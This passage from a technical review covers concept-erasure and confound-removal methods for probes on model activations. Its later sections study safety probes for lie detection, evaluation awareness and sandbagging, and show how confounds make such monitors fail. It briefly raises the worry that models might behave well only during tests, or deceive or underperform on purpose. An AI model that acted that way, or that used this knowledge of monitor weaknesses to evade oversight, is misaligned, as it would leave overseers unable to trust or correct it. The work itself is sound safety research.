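The right-hand side is the link with the nuisance that the target label alone would produce. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether a sentiment probe responds to length when sentiment stays the same. A good sentiment score will still predict length to some extent, so this doesn't suit someone who wants length to be undetectable across the whole dataset.

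On the X-rays, TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear probe's loss. On CelebA, it helped with strongly associated pairs, made almost no difference with moderately associated ones and was very slightly worse than LEACE with the weakest. The planned test across all 85 pairs found no significant benefit after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence for TC-LEACE is limited to strong associations.

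TC-LEACE is also hardest to fit when the labels are strongly associated, because one combination of labels becomes rare. The training data contained only about 100 X-rays with a tube and no collapsed lung, from which the method had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions.

### Preserving the target's covariance

SPLINCE is another extension of LEACE, and it keeps the global goal. In Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, the edit P has to meet two conditions:

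P Cov(h, N) = 0 and P Cov(h, T) = Cov(h, T)

The first condition gives linear guardedness. The second preserves the activations' covariance with the target, so when the target has two classes, the difference between their mean activations stays the same. SPLINCE makes the smallest change to the activations that meets both conditions.

The second condition can make a large difference. Holstege and colleagues trained a language model to recognise biographies of professors and then removed gender, varying how strongly the two labels were associated. When 90% of the professors were men and 90% of the others were women, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance with profession. Orthogonal projection kept 0.1%, so the covariance directions for gender and profession had a cosine of about 0.9995. SPLINCE kept all of it by design, but the bound in *Hidden not Deleted* implies that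 it must lengthen some vectors by a factor of roughly 30.

They also edited the last layer of Llama models that completed prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". The aim was to remove gender stereotypes about professions but keep factual gender, as in "waitress". They measured how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means no effect. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

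| Edit | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three edits removed most of the stereotype effect. Two also weakened the factual effect, while SPLINCE strengthened it well beyond its original size. Applying SPLINCE to the last nine layers raised the figure to 78. This may be welcome when the goal is a fairer model. But a researcher measuring how much the original model relied on factual gender would overestimate that reliance with SPLINCE and underestimate it with the other two edits.

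SPLINCE also cannot bring back target information that LEACE loses. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, linear classifiers retrained on their outputs without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) make identical predictions. In the review example, LEACE shrinks the difference of means to 64% of its original size. SPLINCE restores the difference by multiplying the four scores by 1/0.64, or about 1.56. The typical positive review's score rises from 0.4 to 0.625 and the atypical one's from 1.6 to 2.5. Their order stays the same, and any noise grows by the same factor.

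The choice of edit matters when the classifier stays fixed or when regularisation penalises amplifying a shrunken signal. In those cases, SPLINCE often did better when the target and nuisance were strongly associated. On the full set of 28 professions, which had a weaker association with gender, retrained classifiers were about 81.5% accurate after every edit. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that the AUC of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE. Because SPLINCE guards the nuisance globally and keeps the target signal, their theorem implies that it must leave conditional leakage when the labels are associated.

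### Earlier evidence of collateral damage

Researchers had seen this kind of collateral damage before LEACE. Iterative nullspace projection, a common method at the time, trained a probe for the unwanted concept, projected out the probe's weight vector and repeated this many times. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a probe can give weight to target features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Common training methods favour probes that keep the closest examples far from the boundary. If the target features also separate those examples, using them increases that distance. The projection then removes a mixture of the concept and the target.

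Kumar and colleagues used text length as the nuisance in one experiment. The task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the sentences that contained them were longer. The classifier did not use length at first, so removing length should have left it unharmed. Its accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and fell faster when length and number words were more strongly associated. Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In one case, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any removal.

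This undermined a popular test of whether a model uses a concept, which was to remove the concept and see whether performance drops. Here performance dropped even though the classifier had never used the concept. The total collapse is mainly a problem with the older method, which deletes a new direction at every step, whereas LEACE deletes one direction for a nuisance with two values. But a drop after LEACE still isn't reliable evidence that the model used the concept, since LEACE's effect on the X-ray probe could also come from the association between the labels.

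### When the nuisance is part of the effect

Suppose a researcher uses a probe to study how a model represents threats. The probe also responds to bad reviews and sad news, so the researcher removes the negative sentiment direction from the activations. But threats are usually negative, so adding a threat to a message changes the activation partly by making the message more negative. Negative sentiment is then a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its outcome.

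Suppose the first coordinate of the activation encodes negativity and the second encodes something specific to threats. If adding a threat shifts the activation by (3, 1), removing negativity leaves (0, 1), which has 10% of the original squared length. If the shift is (3, 0), nothing remains, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't respond to threats.

An analyst cannot detect this mistake from the data alone. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, describes an analyst who controls for a mediator, mistaking it for a common cause. The estimated effect is zero, with a narrow confidence interval, although the true effect is 10. More data would only make the wrong estimate more precise. As with the common effects discussed earlier, the analyst has to know from another source which variables cause which.

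TC-LEACE doesn't solve this problem, because harmless texts also differ in how negative they are. The covariance within each label therefore points along the negativity coordinate, and TC-LEACE removes that coordinate.

Whether the removal is a mistake depends on the question. If the researcher wants to know whether the model distinguishes threats from other negative texts, removing negativity is reasonable, and the remaining (0, 1) is the answer. Statisticians call this the direct effect. If the question is how threats change the activation overall, the answer is the total effect, (3, 1), and *Regression and Causality* (2020) advises against adjusting for mediators or anything they influence. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for variables that come after the cause "almost always a bad idea". *Regression and Causality* notes exceptions, because adjusting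 for such a variable can sometimes block the influence of an unmeasured common cause. Global signal regression can have the same problem, since part of the global signal is neural and may belong to the response under study.

A nuisance can also be both a mediator and a flaw in the dataset. If the harmless examples were chosen to be mostly cheerful, part of the difference in negativity between them and the threats comes from that choice and part from the threats themselves. Removing negativity then deletes some of the real effect, while keeping it exaggerates the effect. *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments* (2021) proposes handling a similar dilemma by estimating the bias from each option and accepting the smaller one, which requires a model of the missing variable.

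Researchers who write their own texts can estimate the total effect more simply, without removing anything. They can write each message with and without the threat, let the tone change naturally, and take the average difference between the two versions. If they instead rewrite the harmless version until it is as negative as the threatening one, the average difference estimates the direct effect.

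## Why can a removed nuisance become easier to detect?

Most of the removals described so far make group averages equal, but groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose that after an edit every short review scores 0 on some coordinate, while half of the long reviews score 1 and half score -1. Both groups average 0, as linear guardedness requires. But a classifier that uses the score's absolute value can identify every long review.

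Even a linear score can reveal the nuisance, because linear guardedness concerns convex losses, and accuracy isn't one. In the review example from the previous section, 80% of long reviews have a positive score after LEACE and 80% of short ones have a negative score, so guessing "long" for positive scores and "short" for negative ones is right 80% of the time. Brain researchers face a similar problem. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* notes that a linear classifier can distinguish two conditions from differences in their noise alone, even if their average patterns are identical.

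Leftover differences like these explain only why a nuisance is hard to remove completely. When a nuisance becomes easier to detect than before, it is usually because the edit depends on each item's nuisance label.

### How an edit can record the label

Confound regression subtracts a different amount from each item depending on its nuisance value. Suppose a feature is 1 if a review mentions a price and 0 if it doesn't, and that 52% of long reviews and 48% of short ones mention a price. With equal numbers of long and short reviews, the regression lowers every long review by 0.02 and raises every short one by 0.02:

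| Review | Original | After confound regression |
|---|---|---|
| Long, mentions a price | 1 | 0.98 |
| Long, no price | 0 | -0.02 |
| Short, mentions a price | 1 | 1.02 |
| Short, no price | 0 | 0.02 |

Both groups now average 0.50, so logistic regression would learn nothing about length from the feature. But the feature now has four values instead of two, and each value occurs in only one group, so a decision tree, which classifies items by comparing features with thresholds, can identify length perfectly. The best possible accuracy with the original feature was 52%. The edited feature still correlates with the original at more than 0.999, so a researcher who compared the two would probably not notice the change.

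### Confound-leakage

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, tested how severe this problem can become by using the target itself as the confound. Nobody would do this in practice, but it is the extreme case because no other confound can share more information with the target. If the regression worked as intended, removing the target should make it harder to predict.

In one example, a shallow decision tree predicted which of a bank's customers would take out a term deposit. Both the regression and the tree were fitted on 70% of the customers and tested on the rest. The tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the removal, although the median correlation between the original and edited features was 0.99.

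Hamdan and colleagues tested whether this improvement reflected a real signal by shuffling each feature among the customers, which destroyed its relation to the target. The AUC on shuffled features was 0.48 without the regression and 0.99 with it (0.52 and 0.98 in the preprint, Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022). The signal must therefore have come from the regression. The regression edited each test customer's features using whether that customer had taken out a deposit, so the edited features contained the answer. Shuffling doesn't prevent this, because even a small chance difference between depositors and non-depositors gives the two groups different shifts.

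The preprint also tested the part of each feature that the regression predicted from the confound by itself, and reported an AUC of 1.0. This result adds little, because when the confound is the target, that part is the target label on a different scale.

The researchers repeated the comparison on ten public datasets, five with categories to predict and five with continuous values. After they removed the target, performance improved in eight datasets for decision trees, seven for random forests (which combine many trees), seven for small neural networks and five for support vector machines with curved boundaries. Linear models got worse, as expected. The researchers also simulated weaker confounds, with correlations to the target of 0.2 to 0.8. Removing these improved random forests' performance in five of the ten datasets for at least one strength of confound.

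Leakage through tiny shifts, as in the price example, requires features with limited precision. Hamdan and colleagues simulated a binary feature that was perfectly balanced between the two target classes, and found no leakage because the regression had no difference to subtract. After they swapped two of the feature's values in each part of the data, the AUC was 0.52 without the regression and 1.00 with it. In a heart disease dataset, a decision tree that used two binary features had 117 nodes and an AUC of 0.74 before the regression, compared with five nodes and an AUC of 0.99 after it. Rounding a continuous feature to one decimal place also caused leakage.

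Sparse autoencoder features would probably be vulnerable too. Most of them are exactly zero for any given text, and confound regression would turn those zeros into a different number for each value of the nuisance.

Continuous features can leak information about a removed confound if their distributions have unusual shapes. In one simulation, a feature's distribution had two peaks when the confound was 0 and one narrow peak when it was 1. Equalising the averages moved the single peak into the gap between the other two, where a decision tree could easily separate it. The feature and the target were related only through the confound, but the tree explained 42% of the target's variance after this adjustment, up from 29%. Shuffling within each confound group exposed the leak, but ordinary shuffling did not, because it also destroyed the relation between the confound and the shape of the feature's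 distribution.

The most realistic case concerned attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Hamdan and colleagues had 6,016 speech features from 126 people, half of them with ADHD, and treated age, sex, education and a depression score as confounds. A random forest had an AUC of 0.71 on the original features and 0.86 after they removed all four confounds. When they removed only the depression score, the AUC rose to 0.91, and shuffled features gave 0.84 after the same removal.

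Depression correlated with ADHD at 0.61 in this sample. If the depression scores were normally distributed with equal spread in the two groups, they alone would predict ADHD with an AUC of about 0.86. A classifier that had recovered the depression score from the edited features would therefore have an AUC close to the observed 0.84. Such a system would rely heavily on depression, but a doctor might think it diagnosed ADHD from speech independently of depression.

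*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* also reports slightly better predictions after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the improvement to leakage. The differences were small, so this is weaker evidence than the shuffled ADHD data.

### Networks trained on erased data

EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, described the same risk in a variant called Oracle LEACE, which uses the nuisance label of every item it edits and so can make a smaller change than ordinary LEACE. EleutherAI proved that Oracle LEACE is the same edit as confound regression in the form given in the first section. It warns that the method can make the nuisance easier for nonlinear classifiers to extract. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the removed label better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI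 suspects that Oracle LEACE is most useful for editing the activations of a frozen model, which cannot learn to use the traces the edit leaves. A new nonlinear probe trained on those activations could still learn to use them.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) studies this effect in image classifiers and calls it backfiring. Its method, QLEACE, applies a different map to each class so that all classes have the same average and covariance matrix, which prevents quadratic classifiers from detecting the class. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the original images all lie inside the same high-dimensional box. Each class's map stretches and skews this box differently, and a flexible network can learn to identify the class from the resulting shape.

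Researchers used QLEACE to remove class information from images, then trained networks to predict the class. ConvNeXt and Swin, two modern image architectures, at first learned more slowly from the edited images than from the originals. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss fell sharply and ended below that of networks trained on the originals. The edited images were mostly harder for simple feedforward networks to learn from, but on one of the three datasets they were easier for those with two or three layers.

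The table shows how hard CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, is to learn after the researchers rescaled every pixel to the same average and variance. The measure is the area under the curve of loss against the amount of training data, so lower numbers mean easier learning. ALF-QLEACE applies LEACE and then removes the directions in which the classes' variances differ most, using the same projection for every image.

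| Network | Original | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.08 |

Swin's figure for QLEACE is higher than for the originals, despite the lower final loss, because the measure also counts the slow start.

Ordinary LEACE made learning harder in every architecture. It applies the same map to every image, whatever its class, so its output h' depends only on its input h. By the data processing inequality, h' cannot contain more information about a new image's label than h does.

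But the inequality limits the amount of information, not how easily a classifier can use it. For example, deleting a very noisy coordinate adds no information but can help a classifier that has few training examples. This may explain why the ALF-QLEACE images were easier for ConvNeXt and Swin than the LEACE images, even though ALF-QLEACE begins with LEACE and then removes more. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing high-variance directions helped the networks learn, but their test was inconclusive.

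### Fitting the removal on the wrong data

The opposite error can occur when a researcher fits the removal on the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test sets. Suppose the confound is identical to the target, and the researcher regresses it out of the data for 100 people, then trains on 90 and tests on 10. The regression gives both classes exactly the same average on every feature across all 100 people. If one class is slightly above that average in the training set by chance, it must be below it in the test set, and nine times as far from it if the test set holds a tenth of each class. A classifier that learns the training pattern will therefore tend to misclassify the people in the test set.

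Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found this effect in simulations and in brain scans. On random data, where accuracy should be 50%, accuracy fell to 0% with 1,000 features and a confound identical to the target. It fell less with fewer features or a confound less correlated with the target.

They also tried to predict the gender of 217 people from brain scans after removing brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6. When they fitted the regression on the whole dataset, performance fell significantly below chance in many of the analyses. When they fitted it only on the training data in each round, performance returned to chance on random data and was above chance on the scans.

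A score far below chance is an obvious warning, but if the data contain a real signal, the same bias could reduce a good score to a mediocre one. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the nuisance had accounted for most of the original performance. Probes on language models are at risk of this bias because activations often have thousands of dimensions and labelled datasets can be small.

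Fitting the confound regression on the training data alone does not prevent confound-leakage. Hamdan and colleagues always fitted it this way, and the labels still leaked because the regression used each test item's own confound value.

Discarding items until the target and the nuisance are no longer correlated introduces its own bias, because Snoek and colleagues found that it tends to remove items that are hard to classify. In a simulation chosen to show the effect clearly, their classifier got 75% of the discarded items wrong but only 20% of the kept items. In the brain scans, performance often rose after they discarded 40% to 46% of the people.

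Using target labels during the removal can also exaggerate differences between target groups. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, examined gene expression studies, in which laboratories measure samples in batches that differ slightly for technical reasons. If most patients are in one batch and most healthy people in another, subtracting each batch's average also removes part of the difference between patients and healthy people. Some software therefore estimates the batch and group effects together and subtracts only the batch effects. Researchers then often analyse the result as if there had been no batches.

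This gives an unbiased estimate of the group difference but makes it look too precise. Only comparisons within a batch can separate the two effects, so a batch with n_A samples from one group and n_B from the other contributes an effective sample size of

1 / (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

Suppose one batch has 10 patients and 50 healthy people, and another has 50 patients and 10 healthy people. Each batch has an effective sample size of 8.3 (10 × 50 / 60), for a total of 16.7. An analysis that ignores the batches compares 60 patients with 60 healthy people and gets an effective sample size of 30 (60 × 60 / 120). This inflates the F statistic by a factor of 1.8, so a test meant to give 5% false positives gives about 14%. Collecting ten times as many samples in the same proportions doesn't help, because both effective sizes grow tenfold and their ratio stays the same.

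Nygaard and colleagues confirmed the inflation with random numbers and then reanalysed two published datasets. In the first, which compared a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, the two-step method found 2,011 differing genes, while a single model that included the batches found 11. In the second, the counts were 1,003 and 377. The groups in the second dataset were nearly balanced across batches, and the formula gives an inflation of only 6%, so imbalance alone probably doesn't explain that gap.

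SPLINCE, from the previous section, carries a similar risk because the target covariance it preserves includes chance differences in the fitting data. Researchers should therefore test the target signal on new data.

### What nonlinear probes recover after nonlinear erasure

Recent methods try to hide the nuisance from nonlinear probes without using the labels of new items. LEOPARD, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), trains an orthogonal projection to match the groups' whole distributions, not just their averages. The number of dimensions the projection keeps controls how much it removes.

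Before the edit, a neural network probe identified gender from BERT's encodings of biographies with 99.4% accuracy, where random guessing would give 53.5%. A version of LEOPARD that starts with LEACE and keeps 150 dimensions reduced this to 55.9%, but accuracy at predicting occupation also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions reduced both accuracies to 54.1%. Gender and occupation are associated in these biographies, so some loss of occupation accuracy is unavoidable.

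LEOPARD did less well on tweets in two dialects, which the dataset uses as labels for race. Probe accuracy fell from 88.0% to about 57%, where chance is 50%. Two older methods that use nonlinear edits, FaRM and KRaM, lowered it to 53.7% and preserved more sentiment information.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested erasure on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). MANCE trains a nonlinear probe to detect the concept. For each activation, it finds the direction in which a small change would most affect the probe's output. It keeps only the part of this direction along which similar, unedited activations vary, and removes some of the activation's component along it. It repeats this many times, regularly training a new probe to find what the earlier steps missed. The strongest version,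 MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the largest differences in covariance.

Avitan and colleagues then trained a fresh neural network on the edited activations and compared its accuracy with always guessing the more common label. After LEACE, the network was still 18 to 19 percentage points more accurate on average. Nearly all of this advantage came from gender and safety, because LEACE had removed sycophancy. The advantage was 2.7 to 4.3 points after Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method, and 0 to 1.6 points after MANCE++. Within each range, the advantage depends on how much damage the researchers allowed to a second concept, such as profession when they removed gender.

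These averages make MANCE++ look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out cases where the edit did too much damage, and probes that did worse than the baseline cancel out probes that did better. With at most one point of damage allowed, MANCE++ had a usable result in 33 of the 39 combinations of model and concept, and came within half a point of the baseline in 19. With ten points allowed, it did so in 35 of 39. The researchers also chose the best round of each iterative method using the same test results they reported. The comparison with Obliviator is uncertain because one table in the paper lists 39 usable results for it at the strictest limit and another lists 13.

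The fresh probe was a small network with 128 hidden units, trained on 7,200 examples. A larger probe or more data might recover more, and neither LEOPARD nor MANCE guarantees against this.

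## Does removing confounds make safety probes more trustworthy?

Safety researchers want probes to detect things a model's output may not reveal, such as whether a statement is a lie, whether a request is harmful, or whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use. They usually have to construct the training examples themselves, which ties the target to other features. Lies come with an instruction to lie or a role to play, harmful requests cluster around certain topics, and test questions are often multiple-choice and longer than ordinary messages. A probe can score well on such data by detecting any of these features instead of the target. So after an edit, it matters more whether the probe's score still changes when only the nuisance changes than whether the edit hides the nuisance.

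### Measuring sensitivity to a nuisance

Klein measured this by editing texts. The probes used activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings:

| Target | Nuisance |
|---|---|
| Sentiment about the service in a restaurant review | Sentiment about the food |
| Whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse | Gender |
| Negative sentiment in an Amazon review | Negation, such as "not" |
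| Negative sentiment in an Amazon review | First-person words, such as "I" |

In the most strongly correlated training data, 90% of the texts with the target also had the nuisance, and 90% of those without the target lacked it. Klein then took test texts and changed only the nuisance, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography. The nuisance sensitivity of a probe is

(average change in score when only the nuisance changes) / (average gap in score between the target classes)

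The measure is positive if the score moves in the direction expected from the training correlation. A value of 0 means no net change, and 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target class.

A probe's accuracy predicted this sensitivity poorly. Among Qwen probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe, sensitivity ranged from 0.54 to 0.83 for food, 0.09 to 0.42 for gender, 0.11 to 0.22 for first-person words and 0.03 to 0.12 for negation. Across settings and models, the rank correlation between AUC and sensitivity ranged from -0.61 to 0.38, so choosing the most accurate probe could reduce or increase sensitivity.

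The probes picked up correlations in their own training data. First-person wording is naturally unrelated to sentiment, since it appears in about two thirds of both positive and negative Amazon reviews, while negation is about twice as common in negative reviews. Yet after correlated training, the probes' typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

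The measure depends on edits that change only what they are meant to change. People wrote the restaurant edits and a language model wrote the others. Klein kept only the edits that passed two checks by language models, and human labels confirmed 94% of the restaurant edits that passed. The negation edits are less precise, because replacing "not good" with "bad" can also make the opinion stronger.

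### Erasure compared with better data

Klein's results allow a direct comparison between erasing the nuisance and training on data where it is unrelated to the target. The erased probes are logistic regressions fitted after Klein's within-class projection from the first section. The table gives nuisance sensitivity for Qwen, then Gemma.

| Target and nuisance | Correlated data | Correlated data, nuisance erased | Uncorrelated data |
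|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.83, 0.63 | 0.34, 0.14 | 0.13, 0.00 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.00, -0.01 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 | -0.03, -0.01 |
| Toxicity and group mentioned | 0.40, 0.26 | 0.28, 0.18 | 0.06, 0.01 |

Erasure removed more than half of the sensitivity in the first three settings and hardly changed the AUC. Uncorrelated data worked better in all three. One likely reason is the shortage of rare combinations, which also limits TC-LEACE. With 2,000 training texts and a 90% association, each target class has only about 100 texts with the less common nuisance value.

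The last row comes from an additional test on online comments, where the nuisance is whether a comment mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. Of the five tests, it is the closest to a safety filter. After training on data where these mentions correlated with toxicity, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. Erasure helped least here and lowered AUC by 0.04 to 0.05, partly because it removed a cue that predicted toxicity in the correlated data. This row is less certain than the others because the checks rejected most of the edits, often for changing the comment's claim along with the group.

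Some problems remained after training on uncorrelated data. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe for one can respond to the other even if the labels are unrelated. This overlap may be why erasure still reduced Qwen's sensitivity on the reviews from 0.13 to 0.02 after uncorrelated training. Individual scores also continued to shift. Across Qwen's competitive probes, the typical net shift was 0.07, but the typical absolute shift was 0.25.

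A researcher who cannot collect new data can still change how they choose among probes. Klein picked the probe that best ranked atypical examples, placing those with the target but not the nuisance above those with the nuisance but not the target. When the candidates included erased probes, this rule always chose one. It reduced sensitivity in every setting and model, and lowered AUC by an average of at most 0.007 across the four main settings. All these methods require the researcher to have named and labelled the nuisance.

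### Prompt format and awareness of tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It worries safety researchers because a model with this ability might behave well only during tests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a typical probe for it on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from the opening messages of real user chats. The benchmark questions were longer (a median of 248 characters against 113), so Devbunova first selected chats that matched them in length.

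Matching length did not stop the probe from relying on format. It classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests, but it also classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after a language model had rewritten them in benchmark format. When the rewriting made the requests formal but kept their structure, the false-positive rate was close to zero. Some early benchmark-format rewrites had accidentally included answers, and with those answers present the rate was only 55% to 70%. Removing the answers exposed the full effect of format.

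Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of format and context. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised nearly all the tests in either format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) says this recovered a genuine signal of context. That may overstate the result, because the test items came from the same sources as the training items. One language model had written all the benchmark-style requests, and the conversational "tests" were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset. The probe could have learned to recognise these sources rather than the context. It also classified none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are safety benchmarks.

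Another approach is to build matched pairs from the start. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style, length and topic, which differed only in whether the wording suggested a test or real use. Subtracting within each pair cancels most of what the two prompts share, without estimating a nuisance direction. The resulting direction may still respond to words such as "benchmark" and miss tests without such wording.

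### Finding truth without labels

Most truth probes need people to label statements as true or false, which is a problem if people don't know the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. They gave each question two answers, "Yes" and "No", and recorded the activation for each. The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the final word. To remove it, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and did the same for the "No" activations.

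The probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

[p⁺ - (1 - p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for a bias towards one answer.

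Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this objective isn't specific to truth. Let q be any binary property of a question, coded as 0 or 1, such as whether the question mentions a banana. A probe with p⁺ = q and p⁻ = 1 - q makes both terms zero. Truth therefore scores no better on the objective than any other such property, and which one the probe learns depends on what is prominent in the activations.

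They showed this by adding "Banana" to a random half of their film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy at predicting the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic test, they inserted the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the sentiment.

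*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains that the probe can pick up "Banana", even though the word appears in both versions of a question and should cancel when the probe compares them, because a model may also represent combinations of features. Suppose the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations is d + e for reviews that end in "Banana" and d - e for reviews that end in "Shed". Subtracting the averages removes d, the "Yes" and "No" nuisance, but leaves e and -e. This second nuisance fits the probe's objective very well because the two values are exact opposites.

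They fix this by grouping similar questions into clusters and subtracting the "Yes" and "No" averages separately within each cluster, which also removes e. To avoid clustering by truth, they cluster questions by the average of each question's "Yes" and "No" activations. One answer is true and the other false, so truth should mostly cancel. In the random-word test on Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.77 for CCS and from 0.51 to 0.81 for a simpler method using the top principal component. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94. In the Alice test, CCS improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but the simpler method only improved from 0.68 to 0.69.

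Cluster normalisation does not determine whose beliefs a probe detects. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, CCS had an accuracy of 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". With cluster normalisation, the accuracies were 0.65 and 0.76. Laurito and colleagues concluded that there was no distracting feature to remove, because the prompt had changed the knowledge feature itself.

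### Lie detectors and role-play

The same difficulty affects probes trained with labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. Someone who defines a lie by the character's beliefs would judge the same probes differently.

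At first, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The researchers removed this confound by placing both answers after the same character prompt. They also built a test in which the wrong answer obeyed an instruction and the right one did not. For example, the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "[11]" with "(13)". The table gives AUCs for how well six of the probes ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

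| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Wrong answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
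| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus instructed falsehoods | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The fourth had been trained on honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt, and its performance barely changed. But it failed the last test almost completely, which suggests that it still partly tracked another confound, obedience, after the prompt had been removed as one.

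The researchers trained the last probe themselves, adding a third topic and questions on which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. They labelled answers by factual correctness, so the true answer to these questions was the disobedient one. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since its training addressed that confound directly. Its 0.976 with character prompts is better evidence because its training included no such characters.

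These may not be the only confounds that matter. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and on two similar tests, one for how likely an answer was and one for what a character privately believed, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. There may also be no single direction to isolate, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that different kinds of truth have partly overlapping directions.

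### Labels that always agree

Some confounds cannot be removed by any method. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. A researcher who trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies cannot know whether it detects the true bit or the answer that the game requires, because the two are always the same in those conversations.

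In conversations with rivals, where the required answer is the opposite of the truth, the ally-trained probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the bit, though the model could simply have copied it from the prompt, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels.

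Erasing the required answer would not have fixed the first probe. In the ally data, the activations have the same covariance with the required answer as with the truth, so LEACE would remove all linear information about both. Removing the required answer within each truth class is impossible, because the required answer never differs from the truth in this data.

More testing on honest conversations would not help either. In another experiment, Jayabahu applied two probes to the same Llama-3.1-8B activations. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

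### Which directions can a probe do without?

Removing directions can improve a safety probe if the researcher picks the right ones. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained directly on the test tasks did much better using only the top 100 principal components of the role-playing data, so those components contained the needed information.

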